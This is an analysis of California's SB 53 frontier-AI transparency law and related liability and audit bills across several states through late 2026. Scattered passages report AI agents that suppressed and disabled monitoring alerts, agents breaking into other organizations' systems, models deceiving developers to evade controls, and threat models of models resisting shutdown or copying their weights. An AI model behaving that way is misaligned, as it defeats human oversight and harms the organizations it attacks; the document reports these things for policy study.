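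Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the unredacted text for five years. The act gives no official a routine right to read it, so the attorney general would normally have to use his general powers of investigation to obtain it.

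One kind of reportable incident requires no injury. A developer must report when its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services need not review their reports. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries will not identify companies.

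Covered employees can report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

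Winshell criticizes how few people qualify for this protection, but other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, which the act preserves. That law mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports dangerous but legal conduct may have much less protection.

Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, report incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, but the act sets no civil penalty if they fail to publish or report.

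### How architecture-agnostic the law is

Several parts of SB 53 would still apply if AI technology changed. Its definition of an AI model does not mention language models or neural networks. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes and cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. To qualify, an incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company could commit to managing those risks, and be required to do so, whatever kind of system it built.

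The rules about who is covered are much less agnostic about the type of AI system. A frontier model must be a general-purpose foundation model, so a system trained only on biological data to design viruses might fall outside the law no matter how much compute was used to train it. This restriction has received less attention than the compute threshold, and changing the threshold would not remove it.

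A dangerous general model could also fall outside the law because it took less than 10^26 operations to train. Suppose a dangerous capability requires 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. By 2026, a developer could reach it with about 7 × 10^25 operations and not be covered. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. That threshold would cover the capability in this example through 2027 but not in 2028.

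The companies with the largest training runs will probably remain covered, because they tend to use efficiency gains to build better models. The gap mainly concerns the companies that follow them. It could also matter if developers start combining several smaller models into one system, because the statute counts the operations used to train each model, not those used by the whole system.

The revenue test also means that a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a safety framework. The trade associations similarly argued in September 2025 that the law should apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited the working group's warning that small companies can build influential and risky models. But a test based on risk would require someone to assess a model before determining whether the law applied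 to it.

To address these problems, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The committee expected that the department could recommend criteria other than computing power and revenue, such as a model's capabilities.

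This makes the law easier to correct, but corrections would still be slow. If the department recommends a change at the end of 2026 and the legislature passes an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. The attorney general could have used the power in the July version without waiting for a bill.

The mandatory review also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which turned out to be the law's most obvious weakness in 2026. The department and the legislature can still examine the definition, but the act does not require them to.

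### Ceilings inside the statute

SB 53 sets one clear legal ceiling by preempting local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, therefore cannot require audits that the state does not require. This probably does little harm in practice, because few cities have the staff to supervise frontier AI and the state legislature can still act. But the clause blocks local experiments even when the state does nothing, which is what Buzbee criticized about ceilings.

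The provision on federal incident rules is better designed. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but breaking it also counts as a violation of SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

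This arrangement is close to a floor. If California shortened its reporting deadline to 48 hours, a federal deadline of 15 days would presumably no longer be equivalent. But the federal standard need not require companies to report to California, so they could comply while state legislators lost information meant to help them decide whether to strengthen the law.

Two less prominent clauses could weaken the law further. The Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with federal ones as far as the act's purposes allow, so a narrow federal definition could discourage it from proposing a broader one. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. An agency could therefore use a contract to override part of the law for one company without a vote in Congress.

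In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) treated SB 53 as a minimum for federal rules. He wrote that California would need to align its law with national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill". He wanted to spare businesses duplicate or conflicting duties, but also asked the legislature to preserve SB 53's "high bar".

A federal law exactly as strong as SB 53 would meet that condition. California would then have a reason not to go further, since companies could call any stricter state rule a conflict. The message could therefore support treating SB 53 as a minimum for Congress and, once Congress had acted, as a practical maximum for California. But the message has no legal force, and Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 went well beyond SB 53.

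The findings in the act leave more room for stronger rules. In them, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It also acknowledges that safety depends partly on developers taking due care, which transparency cannot guarantee. The findings don't oblige anyone to act, but they make it harder to argue that the legislature considered the matter settled.

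### How supporters and critics judged it

The Secure AI Project (one of the bill's three sponsors) and allied groups called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They argued for the bill on the grounds that companies had no legal duty to tell the public how they managed severe risks, or to report serious incidents. Wiener presented the bill as proof that safety and commercial success were compatible.

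Anthropic gave a better reason for turning existing practice into law. It warned that without SB 53, developers might "face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as competition increased. A legal duty to publish reduces those incentives because rivals must publish too. But it doesn't remove them, because each company can still lower its standards if it publishes a justification.

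Anthropic also preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description was only partly fair, because SB 1047 also let developers choose their own tests and safeguards.

The leaders of Newsom's working group were more measured, saying in a statement published by the California Governor's Office (2025) that the law "moves us towards" transparency and the principle of "trust but verify". It goes only part of the way, because it does much more for trust than for verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at Carnegie likewise called it a first step, and Stanford Law School's main complaint was the lack of verification.

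Chamber of Progress, by contrast, called the bill's planning requirements impractical. It argued in its letter that companies would have to prepare for speculative misuse and might reveal useful information to competitors or attackers. The security concern was reasonable, and the act partly addresses it by allowing redactions and confidential reports. The complaint about burdens on startups was less convincing by September, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue had to write a safety framework. The group also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the final law.

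Many companies would have preferred federal rules. OpenAI had argued for them when it opposed SB 1047, and even Anthropic wrote that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level", but Anthropic did not think California should wait for Congress. A company that supports a state law because there is no federal one may later support preempting it, so its endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of whether it would defend stronger state rules.

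### The first year in force

In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). While the legislature was considering the bill, his department had estimated that it would need eight staff positions and new funding to cover their cost of about $2 million a year. This is some evidence that a mild law can build the expertise needed for a stronger one, although the hiring plan was not only for SB 53.

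In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, made the first prominent allegation of a breach. It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law.

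Unclear wording is especially a problem when a company writes the rule it has to follow. A regulator can usually clarify its own standard. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to argue that the company had misunderstood its own plan, and companies would have an incentive to keep future plans vague. Minimum standards for the wording of safety frameworks would help, even if developers remained free to choose their safeguards.

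OpenAI called for a broader SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent internal security controls. These changes would address the kind of failure OpenAI had just experienced but would still leave the monitoring to the developer.

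A later disclosure may have come closer to the existing definition. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 required a report only if the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential, the public cannot easily tell whether OpenAI filed one, or whether it had a good reason not to.

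Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, and his office then served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, alongside general monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office said the company had not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified.

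News reports describe Attorney General Bonta's claims against OpenAI as public nuisance and unfair competition, and mention none under SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he challenges. SB 1047 would have let him seek an injunction.

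SB 53 did not block him, because it expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws. In this case the mild rule did not crowd out a stronger legal response, but it also did little to help the state. The subpoena and the suit relied mainly on powers that California would have had even if Newsom had also vetoed SB 53.

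## 2024 to 2026: liability and proposals to trade it for disclosure

Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws that predate frontier models. Liability appeals to people with different views of AI because it can rest on such laws, applies to harm from any kind of system, and needs no new agency. But these people have mostly agreed only to leave existing law alone. In 2024, Newsom vetoed the California bill that would have widened developers' liability, and in 2026 he signed another bill after legislators removed a liability shield from it. Other proposals would have reduced liability in return for disclosure, so one part of the policy core would have displaced another.

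### How negligence applies to a developer

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care.

Someone who sues a developer for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. Courts often judge whether there was a breach by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a $5 million test would lower the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The test would prevent $20 million in harm on average, so a developer would struggle to justify skipping it.

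Causation is often harder to prove. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack, the developer could argue that the criminal would have found the same help elsewhere, or that the crime, rather than the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm. Victims might need the developer's internal test results to rebut these arguments, and they can usually demand those results only after a lawsuit has begun.

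A statute can increase this exposure by creating a new duty, by letting a public official sue, or by imposing strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. It can reduce the exposure by granting immunity or by requiring proof of recklessness. It can also leave ordinary claims unchanged. California made a modest change in victims' favor in 2025 with AB 316, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted autonomously, but the company can still dispute causation.

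### Weil's case for stronger liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable. Weil's premise is that developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Under negligence law, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution and still releases a dangerous model may owe nothing. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for safeguards that no court or regulator had thought to require.

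The most serious reply is that a catastrophe could cause more harm than a company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. Liability therefore gives it reason to spend only about 1% of what removing the risk would be worth to everyone.

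Weil anticipated this problem and proposed that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, but the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. In the example, punitive damages for these near misses would have to cover the missing $9.9 billion of expected loss. If a near miss has a 20% chance of happening, $49.5 billion would be enough. If the chance is 5%, the award would have to be $198 billion, which the developer could not pay either.

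Courts might also refuse to go that high. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. For a near miss that caused $500 million in damage, that suggests a limit of around $4.5 billion in punitive damages. A judge would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that.

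The break-ins of 2026 support Weil's argument a little, because they suggest that near misses may be fairly common. But liability works best for harms that are large but that a developer can still pay for. It is a poor substitute for testing or a release bar against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, although it still gives the developer more reason to be careful than having no liability would.

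### What California's attorney general could sue for

SB 1047 would have created broader public liability than SB 53 did. It would have let the attorney general seek both compensation and punitive damages. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the civil penalty could have reached $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying.

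Under SB 1047, victims would have had to bring ordinary tort claims, because the bill gave them no right to sue for breach of its safety duties. Its statutory duty of reasonable care would probably have strengthened those claims.

SB 53 fines developers up to $1 million for breaking its rules and has no separate fine for causing a disaster. The fine does not compensate for deaths, and victims' families could still sue the developer for far more. The San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 a life, which is the maximum fine divided by 50 casualties, leaves out what a developer could owe in those lawsuits.

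The clause that left Bonta free to sue OpenAI also leaves ordinary tort claims intact. SB 53 might even help plaintiffs, who could compare what a developer did with what it had published. Following a safety framework does not prove that a developer took reasonable care, because the framework may be weak.

Lawsuits can also reveal information that a disclosure law misses. In the 1990s, litigation forced American tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, which showed how much they had known about the dangers of smoking. Trading liability for disclosure could therefore leave the public knowing less about developers.

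### Immunity in return for disclosure

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a limited trade of this kind in June 2025. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* would make a developer immune from civil claims over a model's errors when a licensed professional used the model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the system, and a model specification, which gives the instructions that govern the system's behavior. It would also have to warn professionals about known limitations.

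The disclosure requirements would be stricter than SB 53's in some ways. The specification would include system prompts (hidden instructions the model receives before a user's request) and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. Developers could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction. They would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. If they missed the deadline, they would lose immunity for later harm that the failure to update caused.

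In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis said that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". That is correct, because the immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct, or harm unrelated to professional services. The bill would therefore not protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist.

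Clients would bear the losses. If a doctor relied on a model that recommended the wrong dose, the patient could still sue the doctor. But if the doctor had acted reasonably, the patient might recover nothing, even if the developer had been careless. The bill would override state claims that conflicted with the immunity.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have covered far more catastrophic risk. Fortune (2026) reports that it would have protected frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for over $1 billion in property damage, including when a model helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency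 reports.

OpenAI backed SB 3444. Anthropic opposed it in April 2026, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration because victims could still sue over recklessness, though recklessness is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, the usual basis for an injury claim. PPC Land, a marketing news site, found that a developer could skip the required safety protocol if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it had already evaluated. A developer that misjudged a new model could therefore keep its immunity as long as the mistake was reasonable.

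An immunity clause weakens the case for accepting a mild rule. In the earlier estimate for the period after the veto, holding out for a strong rule was worth as little as 1.6 (a 16% chance of 10), against 3 for the mild rule. If the mild rule also removes a right to sue worth L and rules out the strong rule, accepting it is worth 3 − L, which is less than 1.6 when L exceeds 1.4. It could therefore be reasonable to accept SB 53 but reject a similar law with a broad immunity clause.

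### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

Under the first version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a system was certified at the time of an injury, the defendant would have had a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

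The defense would have covered both the developer of a certified system and businesses that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the software's developer for negligence. The committee concluded that businesses would have had an incentive not to investigate a certified product, since knowing its dangers might help someone prove intentional misconduct.

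Supporters of SB 813 wanted expert bodies to update standards faster than a legislature could. A safe harbor could also make AI safer if it required developers to meet a standard stricter than reasonable care. The committee doubted that competition among certifiers would produce such a standard, because they might lower their requirements to attract developers. It contrasted SB 1047, which "would have created a floor for AI governance", with SB 813, which it said set a ceiling. Developers would have had little reason to do more than certification required.

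Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill despite its safe harbor. The first two objected to how certification would work, citing vague criteria and too small a role for industry. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the liability shield itself. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

In April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. The presumption would have covered developers but not businesses using the system, and a plaintiff could have overcome it with contrary evidence. By June 2026 the bill had no safe harbor, judging by a summary from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Technology trade associations still opposed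 the bill.

The act that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 makes an audit under its standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already treat certification this way, so the final text probably changes little. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. No developer has to hire an auditor, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary.

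The move from near-total immunity to a rule close to ordinary law took 16 months. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and accepted the final text 37 to 0. Removing the immunity did not prevent the bill from passing, but by then the bill also required very little of developers.

### Protection for verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), would require independent assessment of the largest developers. The bill would leave developers open to ordinary claims but protect the IVOs that assess them.

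The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except claims for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, an IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly lacked a justification, and disregarded a known or obvious danger.

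Victims would have to sue in federal court and prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. They could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such request. An IVO that had followed the act and federal guidance could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. A business that had lost only property could not sue the IVO, even over deliberate wrongdoing.

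There is a good reason to give auditors some protection from liability. An auditor that earns a few million dollars from a developer could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and might be unable to buy insurance against one. Few competent firms would do the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. A cap on damages or a government insurance fund would address this problem while leaving careless auditors with something to lose.

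Fathom praised the bill for creating verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would enforce that accountability mainly through licensing. The government would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified failed to keep risk acceptably low, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the licensing system but does not mention the immunity.

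Developers could pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the bill's rules on disclosure, audits and assessment, but that money would not compensate victims. The bill preserves generally applicable state law, which includes negligence. A state law that imposed strict liability specifically on AI developers might also survive. The clause that preserves general law would not cover it, but the bill displaces only state duties concerning transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

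### Bills that would widen liability

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm from defective design or inadequate warnings. The federal government and state attorneys general could also sue. A 2026 Senate draft from Senator Blackburn's office also includes liability for developers and deployers, a federal right to sue, and rules on unconscionable limits to liability.

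These bills fit the architecture-agnostic part of the policy core well, since a product can be defective whatever technology it uses. Support from both parties also suggests that more than one side of the AI risk debate wants more liability. But some of that support comes from concern about chatbots that harm children, which people can share without agreeing about catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs would still have to show that the developer's product caused their injury, which may be hardest when a criminal used the product to harm them.

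### One disaster under each set of rules

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on computing to train a frontier model. It publishes a safety framework and follows it, but the framework omits a $5 million test that its competitors routinely run. The test would have shown that the model could help disable a power grid. A criminal uses the model to disable one, killing 120 people and causing $2 billion in property damage. At $10 million per death, the losses total $3.2 billion. The developer was careless but not reckless, and it met all its reporting duties.

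| Law or bill | What victims could recover from the developer | What the government could collect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to the full loss, if they prove negligence and causation | No SB 53 fine |
| SB 1047 | The same, with help from a statutory duty of care | Damages, and a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation |
| RISE Act | The same as under ordinary law, because no professional was serving a client | Nothing under the act |
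| SB 813, first version | Nothing if the model was certified | Nothing under the bill |
| SB 813, as signed | The same as under ordinary law; an audit would be evidence but would not decide the case | Nothing under the act |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing, if the developer met the bill's publication requirements | No established additional recovery |
| FRONTIER Act | The same as under ordinary law; almost nothing from a careless IVO | No penalty if the developer met the act's requirements |
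| AI LEAD Act | A federal product liability claim, if they prove a defect and causation | Recovery through a suit by a federal or state attorney general |

Under SB 3444, a smaller disaster could cost the developer more. If the same attack killed 90 people and caused $500 million in damage, it would fall below both of the bill's thresholds, so victims could sue for negligence and seek about $1.4 billion. The developer would owe nothing for the larger attack.

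The omitted test would be the victims' best evidence under ordinary law. They could discover the omission by comparing the developer's published framework with those of its competitors, so in this case SB 53's disclosure duty would make a negligence claim easier to bring. They would still have to persuade a court that the criminal could not have succeeded without the model. If the losses were 100 times as large ($320 billion), even a successful claim might leave most of the losses unpaid.

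## December 2025 to November 2026: what states passed after SB 53

Other states' actions after California enacted SB 53 are the nearest thing to a test of whether a mild law crowds out stronger ones. The test is rough because the states watched one another, dealt with the same few companies, and in the summer of 2026 saw the same news about AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems. The answer also depends on what the later laws are compared with. New York's law is stricter than SB 53 but much milder than the bill the state's legislature had passed three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

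### New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Like SB 1047, the RAISE Act barred a developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had dropped independent audits and whistleblower protection to get it passed.

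Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign New York's RAISE Act until December 2025. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that the legislature amends it in its next session. Hochul used this practice to replace most of the act's text with provisions modelled on SB 53, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026.

| Subject | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
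|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Release | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar | No bar |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent an unreasonable risk | Developer follows its own safety framework | Developer follows its own safety framework |
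| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents without injury | Within 72 hours, mostly after harm | Within 15 days, mostly after harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Regulator | No new one; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules | No new one; attorney general enforces |

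The amendments removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The provisions that remained stricter than SB 53 were mostly administrative. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the state laws by a data policy think tank, lists the shorter reporting deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations, the power to write rules, and a requirement that large developers keep their ownership and business filings with the state up to date. The power to write rules may matter most in the long run, because it lets New York tighten some details without a new statute.

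The shorter, 72-hour deadline has limited value because it applies only to incidents that must be reported. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, all three state laws generally require actual harm before an incident becomes reportable, except when a model deceives its developer. New York therefore copied the definition that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported in California. The June 2025 text would probably have covered such an attack, because it included incidents that raised the risk of critical harm even if they hurt no one.

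This is the best candidate for a mild law weakening a stronger one. The timing fits, the replacement text came from SB 53, and Hochul said when she signed the law that it built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark. Companies could ask New York to match California only because California had already passed a law. Supporters of a strong bill could also cite that law, as Singer and Phillips-Robins had expected, but it was just as useful to people who wanted New York to do little more than California.

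But Hochul might have weakened or vetoed the bill anyway. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a release bar when no state had a milder law to copy, and New York's sponsors dropped audits before SB 53 contained any disclosure duties. Whether SB 53 did harm in New York depends on what Hochul would have done without it. To illustrate, suppose the June bill is worth 10, a veto 0, and the amended law 4, slightly more than the 3 used for SB 53 earlier. Suppose also that without SB 53 there was a 30% chance of some other compromise worth 4, and that Hochul would otherwise have signed the June bill or vetoed it. New York would have done better without SB 53 only if the chance of her signing the June bill was above 28%. That is conceivable, but nothing in her later conduct suggests the chance was that high.

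### The campaign against the bill's author

Part of the industry opposed even the weakened law. The political fund Leading the Future, which wanted a single federal policy in place of state laws, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it named Bores, who was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, as its first target and presented his bill as an example of what it opposed.

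Its early advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than over the RAISE Act. This suggests the group did not expect to win votes by criticizing AI safety rules. Voters in a crowded Democratic primary also had many other reasons to choose between the candidates, so the June 2026 result is a poor measure of whether they accepted his law.

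The campaign's effect on other legislators is more relevant, since the backers of such a large fund presumably hoped to make them cautious. New York's legislature still passed the agreed amendments, and Illinois passed a stricter law about half a year after the group named its target. That does not prove the money had no effect, because some legislators elsewhere may have dropped bills without saying why. The campaign does show that giving up the release bar did not end the industry's opposition, just as the cuts to SB 53 had not in California.

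### Illinois adds audits

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the clearest case of a state using SB 53 as the base for stricter rules. It has largely the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk, and the same duty to publish a safety framework, but it also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and $3 million maximum fine for repeat violations match New York's.

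California had dropped such audits from SB 53. Illinois enacted them less than a year after Newsom signed that bill, and its requirement starts two years earlier than California's would have. This suggests that SB 53 did not set an upper limit on what state legislators would consider.

The audits will also affect what companies do outside Illinois. A developer typically writes one safety framework for all its models and sells those models nationwide, so an auditor working under Illinois law will examine much the same plan that the company publishes for California. When a company has to use one set of procedures in every state, the strictest state's law can shape what it does in all of them. This is the opposite of the institutional argument about crowding out, in which companies organize themselves around the mildest rule.

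The audits may not be demanding. An auditor may find only that a company has kept to a weak plan. Illinois also did not create a system for licensing auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so a developer could look for a lenient auditor.

Illinois is especially useful as evidence because its legislature had passed SB 315 by June 2026, before the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack therefore cannot explain why legislators voted for audits, although news of it may have made it easier for Pritzker to sign.

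But Illinois was an exception among states that tried to go further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most pro-regulatory bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This pattern is consistent with crowding out, but it is equally consistent with strong bills having had little chance to begin with. SB 1047, for example, failed before there was any mild law to displace it.

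### Auditors without compulsory audits in California

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organizations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check AI systems against state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither act requires frontier developers to hire these organizations or auditors.

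The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, supports this. In it, he asked officials to advise on requiring large developers to have verification organizations work inside their laboratories, and on requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to produce. He would have had little reason to ask for that advice if the laws he had signed earlier that month had made audits compulsory.

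Illinois currently requires audits but does not license auditors. California is preparing to license them, though nobody has to hire one. A developer could choose a California-licensed auditor for its first Illinois audit in 2028, and California legislators could see how the Illinois audits went before requiring their own.

Newsom's order gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027 to carry out further duties. Those deadlines are quick for a new licensing system, but they limit how soon a mandate could work.

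Making auditors independent will be harder than certifying them. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The same worry helped defeat SB 813's original safe harbor. If California never requires audits, developers will be able to choose whether to be audited and by whom.

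### California's recommendations of November 2026

The executive order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report that the Government Operations Agency wrote with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on November 18. The report proposes that the state set minimum standards for safety and security, which each company currently sets for itself.

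Wiblin describes the report in detail in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, and strongly favors the plan. State-licensed evaluators would have full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their findings unredacted. The company would have to prove that it complied with the standards. If it could not, a court could bar it from developing the model further until it did.

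| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Developer writes its own protocol, subject to a duty of reasonable care | State sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Independent audit once a year | Continuing assessment by licensed organizations |
| Unsafe models | Developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Court can make further development conditional on proven compliance |
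| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls; attorney general can ask a court to act | Developer must prove that its shutdown plan works; state can order a shutdown at once in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents without injury | Most within 48 hours, including any loss of control |
| AI that develops AI | No specific rule | Quarterly reports on computing use, and a state power to cap it |

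On most of these subjects, Newsom now recommends stronger rules than those he vetoed in SB 1047. The proposed cap, which has no counterpart in that bill, would let the state limit the share of a company's computing that goes to AI doing AI research. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human input. SB 1047 required companies to be able to shut down their models. Under the new recommendations, they would have to prove that their shutdown plans work and look for ways the plans might fail, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere.

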